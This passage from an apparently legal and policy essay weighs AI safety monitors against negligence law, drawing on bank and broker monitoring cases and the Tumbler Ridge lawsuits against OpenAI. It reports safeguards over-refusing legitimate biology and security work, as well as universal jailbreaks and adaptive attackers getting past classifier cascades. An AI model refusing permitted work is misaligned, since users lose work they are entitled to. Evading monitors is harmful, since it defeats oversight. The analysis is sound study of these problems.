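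The improvement in security is also less certain than it appears in the table, because there were few failures. If the last design were no more secure than the first, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious failures on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The results cannot show whether the last design is more secure than the other cascade. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for that cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

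### What other developers report

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in the public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues studied only users' inputs, not the model's answers. When they combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using Flash on about 8% of inputs, the combination had a lower weighted error rate than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. Such a combination could also beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. But probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones until the researchers redesigned them, and none of their techniques did much to stop attackers who adapt to the monitor.

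For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the recall of its cascade on a deliberately difficult set of examples.

| Harm | Prompts | Outputs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If the three columns cover the same examples, checking both sides of an exchange helped a lot in biology but very little in cybersecurity. If the two checks' misses had been independent, overall recall would have been about 99% in biology and 95% in cybersecurity. Both checks apparently tend to miss the same cybersecurity exchanges. OpenAI gives no false positive rate alongside these figures, so they are weak evidence of a good monitor, because a monitor that flagged everything would have 100% recall.

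The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours. Its testers could see the monitor's written reasoning and verdicts, which real attackers cannot see. Before the launch, OpenAI worked to fix the weaknesses the testers reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested the safeguards of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through roughly halved. They also refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. These figures include refusals by both the model and the monitor. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many requests of each kind people send.

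### A billion exchanges

Suppose that a billion exchanges include 1,000 harmful ones, and that a cascade has 95% recall and a 0.05% false positive rate. It catches 950 harmful exchanges and misses 50. The other 999,999,000 exchanges are harmless, and the cascade wrongly flags 0.05% of them, or about 500,000. Its precision is

950/(950 + 500,000) ≈ 0.19%,

so only about one flag in 527 is correct.

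The false positive rate is realistic, since it matches the share of traffic that Anthropic's system flagged. Precision would be much higher for a more common harm. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in 100,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers in ChatGPT would break its harassment policy, though it warns that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. At that rate, the same cascade would catch about 82,000 harassing answers in a billion, and 14% of its flags would be correct.

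Test scores that combine precision and recall can hide this problem. OpenAI reports an F1 score of 82.9% on a moderation test for gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model similar to the second stage of its cascade. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it depends on the share of test items that are harmful. If half of them were, and precision and recall were equal, the false positive rate would be about 17%. At that rate, the model would wrongly flag about 170 million exchanges in a billion if it screened everything by itself.

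The next table shows how the count changes with the number of stages and the threshold. The first row uses the 5.5% of traffic that Anthropic's probe escalated. The recall figures are invented. The last column assumes that the system blocks every flagged answer, that each missed harmful exchange causes a $50,000 loss, and that each wrongly blocked answer costs the user and the company five cents.

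| Set-up | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | False flags | Precision | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 980 | 20 | 55 million | 0.002% | $3.8 million |
| Both stages | 950 | 50 | 500,000 | 0.19% | $2.5 million |
| Both stages, higher threshold | 700 | 300 | 50,000 | 1.4% | $15 million |
| Both stages and a third check | 855 | 145 | 10,000 | 7.9% | $7.3 million |

The two-stage cascade costs the least, although more than 99.8% of its flags are wrong. Adding the third check saves $24,500 by preventing 490,000 wrong refusals, but it lets through another 95 harmful exchanges, which cost $4.75 million. Low precision is therefore not a good reason to stop blocking answers when a wrong block costs so little.

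It is a good reason not to do anything harsher on the basis of one flag. Suspending an account may cost an innocent user far more than five cents, so a company should run the third check first. The third check also makes human review practical. Reading all 500,950 flags at a minute each would take about 1,040 people a day, and only one exchange in 527 would be harmful, so rare that they would probably miss many. After the third check, 23 people could read all the remaining flags, and about one in 13 would be harmful.

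### Choosing a threshold

A company can compare thresholds by estimating the average cost of errors per exchange:

p(1 − R)L + (1 − p)Fc.

Here p is the base rate, R is recall, L is the loss from a missed harmful exchange, F is the false positive rate and c is the cost of a wrong flag. In the example, pL and (1 − p)c are both about five cents, so a one-point rise in recall saves about as much as a one-point rise in the false positive rate costs. If a missed exchange cost $50 million, the same rise in recall would save 1,000 times as much.

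The right threshold can therefore differ greatly between harms. Blocking everything the first stage flags would catch 30 more harmful exchanges than the two-stage cascade, but it would also wrongly refuse 54.5 million more requests. If each wrong refusal costs five cents, the extra blocking is worthwhile when the average loss from a harmful exchange is more than about $91,000. A company might object that refusing 5.5% of all requests would cost more than five cents per refusal, because users would leave for a competitor with weaker safeguards.

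In most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues fixed the false positive rate by setting each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of a collection of public conversations. This makes the comparison fair, but a company that sets its final threshold this way has to accept whatever recall results. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds that minimised a weighted sum of false positives and false negatives, giving the most weight to false positives on ordinary traffic. That can be sensible when harm is rare, but in a negligence suit the company should be able to explain its weights by the size of the harm, not only by how many refusals its customers will tolerate.

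The company has a commercial reason to set the threshold too high. It loses customers when it refuses harmless requests, but it pays for missed harm only if a victim sues and proves carelessness. The victim may be someone who has never used the service and has no say in how it works.

Wrong refusals also affect some users more than others. Suppose one million of the billion exchanges concern advanced biology and account for half of the 500,000 false flags. The system then refuses a quarter of the biologists' requests, while most other users never notice. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that its safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. When OpenAI's misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or its coding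 tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

OpenAI gives vetted biologists and security researchers wider access, which is a better remedy for false flags than raising the threshold for everyone. It eases the burden on the people who get most of the false flags, so the company can keep a strict threshold for everyone else. People who do legitimate work outside a recognised organisation may find it harder to qualify.

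### Finding what the monitor missed

A company can check a monitor by sampling what it passed, as lawyers do in an elusion test. In the example, the two-stage cascade passes about 999.5 million exchanges, of which 50 are harmful, or about one in 20 million. A random sample would need about 60 million exchanges to have a 95% chance of including a harmful one.

The company can find misses more efficiently by searching where they are likely. The second stage cleared 54.5 million exchanges that the first stage had flagged, including 30 of the 50 misses. That is about one miss in 1.8 million exchanges, too few for people to find by reading at random. The company could run a slower, more accurate model over that group afterward and have people read what it flags. It would also need a random sample of the exchanges that the first stage passed, because the other 20 misses are there. Even one miss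 in that sample would reveal a serious gap, although finding none would prove little.

Most companies will instead measure recall on a collection of known harmful exchanges. This usually overestimates recall in real use, because the collection leaves out harms that nobody has recognised. Suppose a monitor catches 950 of 1,000 known harmful exchanges, but the traffic contains another 500 of an unfamiliar kind, of which it catches 100. Its measured recall is 95%, but its true recall is 1,050 out of 1,500, or 70%. The error is larger if the company found its known examples with an earlier version of the same monitor. A deliberately difficult test set, like OpenAI's, lowers the estimate, but it still cannot include a kind of harm nobody has thought of.

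People who want a harmful answer also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the monitor, someone who makes 14 attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers who learn from each refusal will do better than that. But 14 attempts from one account would produce about 13 flags, so a company that examines flags by account can notice a person it would miss by judging each exchange separately. OpenAI says accounts that reach certain risk thresholds may undergo further automated review and sometimes human review. An attacker can respond by using several accounts.

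Anyone who relies on a recall figure should ask who assembled the test set and whether the testers could adapt to the monitor. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on different kinds of data from those used to set the thresholds. This gives a more realistic estimate than testing on similar data, but it can't show how well the monitor would handle methods invented after the test.

### Monitors and human review

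Companies have a good argument for preferring monitors to human readers. A monitor can score a billion exchanges without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. When a harm is well defined and there are plenty of examples of it, a person reading every exchange might well catch fewer harmful ones than the cascade does.

The company still needs human review. The monitors described here screen for help with weapons and cyberattacks, or for agents that exceed their instructions. They would not have caught the invented lawsuit against Mark Walters and would not catch most wrong drug doses. When the stakes are high enough, people need to review such outputs individually. The company also needs people to recognise new kinds of harm, check the labels used to train the monitor and hear complaints from users it has wrongly blocked.

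Negligence law does not demand perfect precautions. A monitor can therefore be a safeguard even if a determined person can get past it, though some critics argue otherwise. If a cascade stops 950 of 1,000 harmful exchanges and costs less than the harm it prevents, a careful company should run it. High recall also makes it easier for claimants to prove causation against a company that ran no monitor.

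The critics have a stronger case when a company uses the monitor to justify releasing a more dangerous model. Anthropic said in 2025 that it hoped its classifiers would let it deploy models that could significantly help people trying to make weapons. Manohararajah and Thangarasa note that it introduced the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If the company would otherwise have held such a model back, the release has exposed people to the 50 harmful exchanges that the monitor misses, and the monitor has not saved 950 people from harm. The company has to show that the model's benefits justify those 50 exchanges.

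## How regulators have judged automated screening in banking, credit reporting and online platforms

Banks used automated monitoring long before AI companies did. The Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering, requires them to watch customers' payments for signs of crime, and a large bank can do that only with software. Authorities have also judged automated screening by stockbrokers, credit bureaus and online platforms. None of these authorities expects people to look at every item, but they assess the software in different ways.

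### What a bank's monitor has to cover

A bank's monitoring system applies rules called scenarios, such as one that flags unusually large cash deposits. When transactions match a scenario, the system raises an alert and an analyst examines it. If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank reports it to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

In October 2024, TD Bank and its American parent company pleaded guilty to crimes under the Bank Secrecy Act and agreed to pay over $1.8 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). The statement of facts in the Justice Department's *TD Bank N.A. plea agreement* (2024) says that the bank's monitoring system did not screen 92% of transactions from January 2018 to April 2024. These 14.6 billion transactions, worth $18.3 trillion, included most checks and all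 domestic payments through the automated clearing house, the network that carries wages and direct debits.

The payments the monitor screened tended to be larger. It skipped 92% of the transactions but 74% of the money, and the average screened payment was about $5,000, compared with about $1,250 for the average skipped one. A company's coverage figure can therefore differ greatly depending on what it counts. An AI company that screens 8% of its outputs might be covering most of the danger or very little of it.

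Low coverage did not break the law by itself. The act requires a risk-based programme, and the prosecutors accepted that some of the skipped payments were low-risk. But by about 2011 the bank had chosen which types of payment to skip, and it did not systematically review that choice for more than a decade. In its 2012 risk assessment, the bank raised its rating for clearing-house payments to "medium", largely because nobody was monitoring them. Staff proposed monitoring scenarios for these payments, but an executive rejected them. The Rhode Island bank that won its case over forged checks had also left most small checks unexamined, but it had studied what that would cost.

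A company can also claim to monitor an activity when its monitor would almost never flag it. TD began offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, in 2017, and added it to two existing monitoring scenarios in 2020. These raised an alert when a personal customer's deposits exceeded $10,000 or transfers exceeded $9,000 within five days. But personal customers could move at most $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days, so the scenarios could almost never catch anyone. The bank still told its regulator that it was monitoring Zelle. An AI company would make the same mistake if it tuned a monitor on long chats and then counted one-line API requests as covered.

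### Testing just below the threshold

U.S. Bank screened payments but limited the number of alerts to what its staff could handle, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, February 2018). According to a Justice Department filing, the bank had only 32 investigators when its assets exceeded $340 billion.

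U.S. Bank knew it was missing suspicious transactions because it ran below-threshold tests, in which staff investigate a sample of items that scored slightly too low to raise an alert. If many of them are suspicious, the threshold is too high. Staff regularly found that the bank should have reported more than 25% of the sampled transactions, and sometimes as many as 80%. Employees asked for more staff and lower thresholds, but the bank stopped the tests and hid the alert limits from its regulator. Its parent agreed to pay $528 million, and the bank owed FinCEN another $70 million.

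The bank later re-examined six months of transactions without the old limits. This produced 24,179 more alerts, which led to 2,121 reports. About 91% of the extra alerts did not lead to a report, but that did not excuse the bank for suppressing them.

The method suits AI monitors well because they score every output. Suppose a company blocks outputs that score above 0.8, and another 200,000 a day score between 0.7 and 0.8. People could read a random 3,000 of these for about $1,000. With the losses assumed earlier, $50,000 for a missed harmful output and five cents for a wrong block, lowering the threshold to 0.7 is worthwhile if more than one in a million of these outputs is harmful. Finding even one harmful output in the sample would be a strong reason to lower the threshold, but finding none would not justify keeping it at 0.8. The zero-event bound would still allow a harmful rate of up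 to one in 1,000, which is 1,000 times the break-even rate.

A below-threshold test finds only harm that the monitor nearly flagged. The company still needs to review a random sample of everything else, including traffic that the monitor never scores, such as TD's clearing-house payments.

TD's managers knew about the U.S. Bank case. The plea agreement describes a February 2018 settlement by an unnamed bank, evidently U.S. Bank, that had stopped testing below its thresholds. A senior TD executive assured an internal committee that TD did "a lot of analysis" below each threshold. But from 2018 to 2022, TD tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 American scenarios.

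### Who signs for the monitor

New York made such testing a written duty in 2016, in a regulation known as Part 504. The state's Department of Financial Services had found shortcomings in banks' monitoring, as the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations explain. The text on Justia requires a bank to

- test the whole system before and after it goes into use, including the data that go in and the alerts that come out,
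- write down its scenarios, its thresholds and the assumptions behind them,
- keep analysing whether they still make sense, and
- identify every source of relevant data and check that the data reach the monitor complete.

The bank must also fund the programme and record any serious weaknesses and its plans to fix them. But the regulation does not specify what share of payments a monitor must cover or how many suspicious ones it may miss, so the bank has to choose those figures itself and be ready to defend them.

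The New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Annual Board Resolution or Senior Officer(s) Compliance Finding* requires the board or a senior officer to file a statement by April 15 each year that the bank complies, and requires the bank to keep the supporting records for five years. ACSS (2016), an association of sanctions specialists, saw the regulation as a way to pressure boards and senior managers. Whoever signs has a reason to ask for the test results first, and will find it hard to claim later that nobody mentioned the problem, although the signature itself does not make a monitor work better. TD's plea agreement similarly requires the chief executives and the senior compliance and risk officers to certify, shortly before its term ends, that the bank has met its obligations.

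Federal policy may be moving towards leniency for well-designed programmes. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed that once a bank has properly established its programme, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious deficiencies in how the bank runs it. Under the proposal, auditors and examiners should not substitute their "subjective judgment" for a bank's reasonable, risk-based choices. Debevoise's *From Check-the-Box to Effectiveness* (2026) notes that a final rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues it.

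The proposal also accepts that banks cannot detect every illicit payment, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026). AI companies would like this kind of process standard. Regulators could still punish a bank like TD under it, because inadequate coverage of higher risks is among the possible failures listed in McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*. But elements of TD's programme also "appeared adequate on paper", and the danger is that a well-designed programme could deteriorate for years before anyone considers the failure serious enough to act on.

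### When a broker's unread messages count as reviewed

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers, has gone furthest in specifying when a firm may leave messages and trades unreviewed. Its rule *3110. Supervision* requires firms to review staff messages on certain subjects, such as customer complaints, and to decide how much of the rest to review based on risk. A licensed supervisor does not have to examine every trade in detail if the firm has a reasonable system for finding the riskiest ones. A firm that lets employees write to customers without prior review must train them, document the training and check afterwards that they follow its procedures.

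The rule requires the firm to record who reviewed the message, which message it was, the date, and what the firm did about any significant problem. It also states that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." However, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-10* (2014) says that messages a screening tool has not flagged can count as reviewed without a person reading them, if the system records that it screened them. The supervisor must understand the tool's limitations and is responsible for any flaw in its criteria that makes the system unreasonable.

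This rule is a sensible compromise, and more honest than having Cigna's doctors sign denials they had not read. But unless somebody tests the criteria, a firm could screen every message for a few useless keywords and report that it had reviewed them all.

FINRA's settlements show where automated screening fails, though firms settle without admitting the findings and the settlements are not court rulings. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Deleting Electronic Communications Records* reports that one firm had not connected all its shared mailboxes to its review system and failed to review about 521,000 messages in time. The firm's $850,000 fine also covered deleted records. The firm was apparently Ally Invest, since ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Hits Ally Invest Securities With $850K Fine Over Emails* (2025) reports the same fine. That article says the firm failed to preserve some 22.6 million messages.

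FINRA (2026) reported several more failures in June 2026. Great Point Capital set its alerts for market manipulation so narrowly that they excluded some of the trading they were meant to catch. Its supervisors also marked over a thousand misleading sales emails from one employee as "compliant". At MCAP, some supervisors reviewed their own messages, and the firm tested its money-laundering controls in 2023 and 2024 using data about three years old, so the tests missed changes in its business. An AI company has the same problem if it tests its monitor on conversations with a model two generations old.

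FINRA currently requires a licensed supervisor to approve most promotional material before a firm sends it to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposes to let firms decide which material needs this approval, partly because of the "speed and volume of AI-generated communications". Firms would have to consider the product's complexity, whether the message recommends an investment, and whether it seems tailored to one person. They would also have to keep evidence that they followed their procedures. A firm would remain fully responsible for a misleading message, whether a person or an AI wrote it. FINRA took comments until September 11, 2026.

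The same proposal is a rare example of a regulator deciding that an error rate is low enough. Firms must now file advertisements that compare funds' performance at least ten business days before using them, and FINRA wants to let them file up to ten business days afterwards. FINRA received 1,315 of these advertisements from 2023 to 2025, and 176 broke its rules. It considers this 13% "relatively low" and the added risk small, though 13% would not be a suitable benchmark for medical advice. FINRA can accept that rate partly because there are few of these advertisements and it will still receive every one.

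### Credit reports and an error anyone could foresee

In banking and brokerage, the main worry is what the software misses. A credit bureau's software is more like a chatbot that falsely accuses someone of a crime, because it does harm by reporting false information about people. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires bureaus to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". This is a negligence standard, so a false report does not violate it if the bureau's procedures were reasonable.

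Trans Union, one of the three large American credit bureaus, sold car dealers and other businesses an add-on that checked customers against a Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans may not do business. The software compared only first and last names. In 2005, when Sandra Cortez was trying to buy a car in Colorado, it matched her with Sandra Cortes Quintero, a Colombian on the list who was 27 years younger, even though Trans Union had Cortez's date of birth and the list gave the other woman's. Cortez complained repeatedly, but the bureau did not fix the problem.

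A jury found that Trans Union had wilfully broken the law and awarded $50,000 in compensation and $750,000 in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $100,000. In Cortez v. Trans Union (2010), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the verdict and the reduced award.

Nobody expected Trans Union to have a person read every report. Its software fell short of the legal standard because the error was easy to foresee, since many people share a name, and because comparing birth dates would have prevented most such errors. If two people with the same name were born on random days over a span of 60 years, the chance that they share a birth date is about one in 22,000. Some entries on the list lack a full date of birth, so the comparison could not have removed every false match. But it would have cost almost nothing per report, so Cortez, unlike Mark Walters, could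 name a precaution that the company should have taken.

TransUnion was still matching by name alone in 2011, when a Nissan dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because of an alert. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files had carried false alerts during seven months of that year, and won at trial. In his dissent in the Supreme Court case, TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), Justice Thomas pointed out that the company could not confirm that even one alert it had sold was correct.

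The majority left in place the finding that the procedures were unreasonable. It held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to a business could sue over them in federal court. It compared the alerts on the other 6,332 people to a defamatory letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. A company whose careless process produces thousands of errors can therefore be liable for only a minority of them, which weakens its incentive to fix the process.

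Businesses should be careful about citing the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's November 2021 advisory opinion that matching by name alone is not a reasonable procedure. The Bureau withdrew it in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The statute did not change, and the Cortez decision still binds federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware.

### Online platforms and proportion

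Article 8 of the European Union's Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general obligation on online services to monitor what users post. The Act does require platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year how their services, including their moderation systems, contribute to serious risks such as the spread of illegal content. They must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks, and independent auditors check their compliance every year. Platforms must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong, which neither Part 504 nor Rule 3110 requires.

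The European Commission came closest to judging a moderation system in June 2025, when it published preliminary findings against the shopping site AliExpress. It found that the company had underestimated the risk of illegal products because it had not properly considered its limited moderation resources. It also found systemic failures that let dishonest traders manipulate the moderation system. AliExpress had the right to respond to these provisional findings.

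A month later the Commission made preliminary findings against another shopping site, Temu, using mystery shoppers, who found that customers were very likely to come across illegal products such as unsafe baby toys. It also criticised Temu for basing its risk assessment on general industry information instead of on its own marketplace. An AI company that quotes published error rates for "large language models" would be open to the same criticism. The Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not moderation.

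Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 also relies on risk assessments and proportionate measures, and what is proportionate depends partly on the provider's size and capacity. It has no general equivalent of Article 8, although the regulator, Ofcom, may not use its codes of practice to recommend automated scanning of private messages. For some services, the codes recommend software that compares images with a database of known child abuse material. They also recommend that providers strike an appropriate balance between precision and recall and have people review a suitable proportion of the matches.

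Under the British act, a provider that follows the measures in Ofcom's codes counts as having met the duties those measures cover. Companies therefore know in advance what is enough and can plan for it, but the public bears the risk from gaps in the codes until Ofcom revises them.

### Which tests suit AI outputs

| | Banking | Brokerage | Credit reporting | Online platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
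| What must the system cover? | Payments according to risk, with complete data | Listed subjects, plus others according to risk | Every report | The main risks, with no general monitoring duty in the EU |
| How do authorities measure error? | Tests below the threshold and later re-examination | Checks of the screening criteria and of past reviews | False statements about individuals | Published accuracy indicators, audits and test purchases |
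| Who certifies? | The board or a senior officer, in New York | A named supervisor answers for the system | Nobody under the accuracy duty | Independent auditors for the largest platforms in the EU |
| What counts as failure? | Known gaps that the bank leaves open | Unreasonable criteria or empty reviews | An inaccurate report from unreasonable procedures | Poor risk assessment or inadequate measures |

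The banking tests are the easiest to apply to AI. A company can list the kinds of traffic its monitor skips, give a reason for each, and reconsider the list whenever it launches a product. It can also run below-threshold tests every month at little cost. A company that did neither would struggle to explain why, since banks must do much the same with older software.

The credit-reporting test works best for outputs that the company can check against something. If a chatbot calls a real person a criminal, software could look for a source before the user sees the answer. Medical advice often can't be checked against a fact like a birth date, so the claimant would need to identify another inexpensive change that would have prevented the error.

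The European ban on general monitoring is a limited precedent for AI companies because it protects people who post on a platform from constant surveillance by the company that hosts them. An AI company's own model writes the outputs, so screening them does not intrude on anyone's speech in the same way. Screening users' prompts does raise the privacy concern. Proportionality is a more useful principle, particularly for small deployers that cannot afford the tests large developers can run.

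All these duties come from statutes or industry rules, so an AI company does not owe them under ordinary negligence law. A claimant could still use them to show that a precaution is practical and that other industries can afford it.

These cases are much less help to a company that wants to know when it has done enough. The TD case establishes that screening 8% of transactions, with no good reason for skipping the rest, can be a crime, but it leaves open whether 50% would have been acceptable. U.S. Bank's tests found that at least a quarter of the sampled transactions deserved a report, but no one had to decide whether 2% would have been tolerable. Both banks also acted wilfully, which is far worse than carelessness, so a company could behave much better than either of them and still be negligent. The public record is also lopsided, because authorities publish the cases in which a monitor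 failed and rarely describe a monitor that an examiner found good enough.

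## What a company owes once its system has flagged a danger

When a monitor flags a conversation, the company has a warning about a particular user. If that user later hurts somebody, the claimant will argue that the company knew about the danger, and the company can no longer say that it couldn't tell which of a billion exchanges would lead to harm.

### Three meanings of "knew"

A company has actual knowledge of a danger, such as one user's plan to attack a school, if someone there who is responsible for dealing with it is aware of it. It has constructive knowledge if nobody is aware of the danger but somebody would have been if the company had taken reasonable care. It has general awareness if it knows that a kind of harm occurs somewhere in its traffic, but not where.

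Courts usually attribute to a company what its employees and agents know, so a flag that none of them has read does not give the company actual knowledge. It may create constructive knowledge if a careful company would have had someone read it. Whether a careful company would have done so depends on how serious the danger is and how often such flags are right. In the earlier example of a monitor, only one flag in 527 was correct after two automated stages, and one in 13 after a third. But even at one in 527, a flagged case is about 1,900 times as likely to be a real danger as a case picked at random, because the base rate is one in a million.

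Once an employee reads the conversation, the company has actual knowledge of what the user wrote. But it may still not know whether anyone is in danger, because the user could be venting or drafting a thriller.

### Counterfeit silver on eBay

The best-known American decision on general and specific knowledge is Tiffany v. eBay, which the Second Circuit decided in 2010. Tiffany sued eBay because sellers were selling counterfeit Tiffany silver on the site. eBay knew about the problem in general and spent up to $20 million a year making the site safer. When Tiffany reported a particular listing, eBay removed it, usually within a day.

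The court ruled for eBay on this claim. A service is liable for its users' trademark infringement only if it has "more than a general knowledge" that some of them are selling counterfeits, and eBay acted on the listings it knew about. The court added that a service with reason to suspect infringement may not deliberately avoid learning the details.

A flag on one account resembles Tiffany's report about one listing, because each identifies something specific for the company to check. But Tiffany owned the trademark and had to state a good-faith belief that the item was counterfeit, so its reports were presumably correct far more often than one time in 527.

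An AI company should also be careful about citing the case in a negligence suit. Trademark law required knowledge of particular listings, but negligence requires only that the harm was foreseeable. If the company knows in general that one output in a million injures someone, that is enough to establish P, the probability of harm in the Hand formula, and so to require a precaution that applies to all traffic.

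### Knight Capital's 97 emails

Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012. A technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, and when the market opened at 9:30 that server began sending millions of unintended orders. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop them. Between about 8 a.m. and the market's opening, one of Knight's systems had sent a group of staff 97 emails about an error that the faulty installation had caused. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

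Knight agreed in October 2013 to pay a $12 million fine to settle charges from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC said the emails had given Knight a chance to find the fault before trading began. It did not need to show that anyone at Knight knew of the fault, because it charged the company with having inadequate risk controls. An AI company that stores its flags in a database nobody checks could face the same criticism.

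One employee could have read all 97 emails in a few minutes, and every one concerned a real fault. But when a system raises half a million flags, nearly all of them false, a careful company has to sort them and make sure the most serious reach someone who can act.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, killed her mother and her younger half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

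OpenAI's automated system had detected her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described what happened next in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Reviewers considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. She then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public.

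Families of seven people killed or injured sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April. Thirty more people who had been at the school, including students and teachers, sued on September 2 (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, NPR, 2026). British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province and the local school board filed their own suit on September 21 to recover public money spent on policing, health care and replacing the school. Sharma counts 38 cases in all in the federal court in San Francisco (*B.C. sues OpenAI*, a consultant's analysis of the complaint, 2026).

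The claimants allege that OpenAI's investigators concluded that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that others in the company overruled them. The September complaints blame officials responsible for public relations. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR this was false, saying that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part. Nobody has yet proved either account in court.

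Sharma found that the province's eight claims match the first eight in one of the families' complaints. Four of them depend most on what OpenAI knew or had promised.

| Claim | What the claimants allege | What they still have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn the police | Reviewers found a credible threat and managers decided not to report it | That an AI company owes such a duty at all |
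| Negligent entrustment | OpenAI supplied ChatGPT again to someone it had banned for violent misuse | That the rule on handing over dangerous things, such as cars, covers a chatbot |
| Aiding and abetting | OpenAI kept supplying ChatGPT despite what it knew | Actual knowledge and intent |
| Negligent undertaking | OpenAI publicly took on the job of detecting and referring threats, and did it carelessly | That the police or the public relied on it |

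Aiding and abetting is probably the hardest of these to prove. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies did not aid a terrorist attack merely by knowing that the group behind it used their services. OpenAI had a warning about an individual, which is much more than those companies had, but the warning does not show that OpenAI intended to help her.

### OpenAI's answers and the judge's first ruling

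OpenAI has argued that the cases belong in British Columbia because the shooting concerns the province's police, mental-health treatment, firearms rules and schools (Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026)). The witnesses and records are there too. The province's attorney general answered that OpenAI decided in the United States not to report the account (Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026)). OpenAI is also resisting an inquiry by the province's privacy commissioner, who ordered it in September to produce records about its policies and ChatGPT's exchanges with the shooter. It has asked a British Columbia court to review the order (La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026)).

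OpenAI's other main argument is that it had no duty to tell the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which draws on a TechCrunch report, OpenAI says it doesn't have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It also says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

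OpenAI can use those figures as evidence that its model's responses were aimed at safety, but the claimants can use them too. A careful company would treat a single refusal as routine, but software could easily count hundreds of refusals to one person, and that pattern might justify a closer look at the account even if no single message did.

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had not ruled on the forum or the duty by early December. On December 3 she refused OpenAI's request to keep the shooter's conversations entirely secret, as The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. She allowed redactions of weapon-making advice and some references to other people, and put off a decision on the complete logs. She said a "central issue" in the cases was how ChatGPT responded to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental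 health problems. Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* describes a 90-page complaint that sets out some of the conversations.

Another judge in the same court has let at least part of a different suit against OpenAI go ahead. That case concerns a man who killed his mother and himself after using ChatGPT, according to the claimants' law firm, Hagens Berman. In a Florida suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It is harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known over Tumbler Ridge, because its staff had reviewed the account.

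### The therapist's duty

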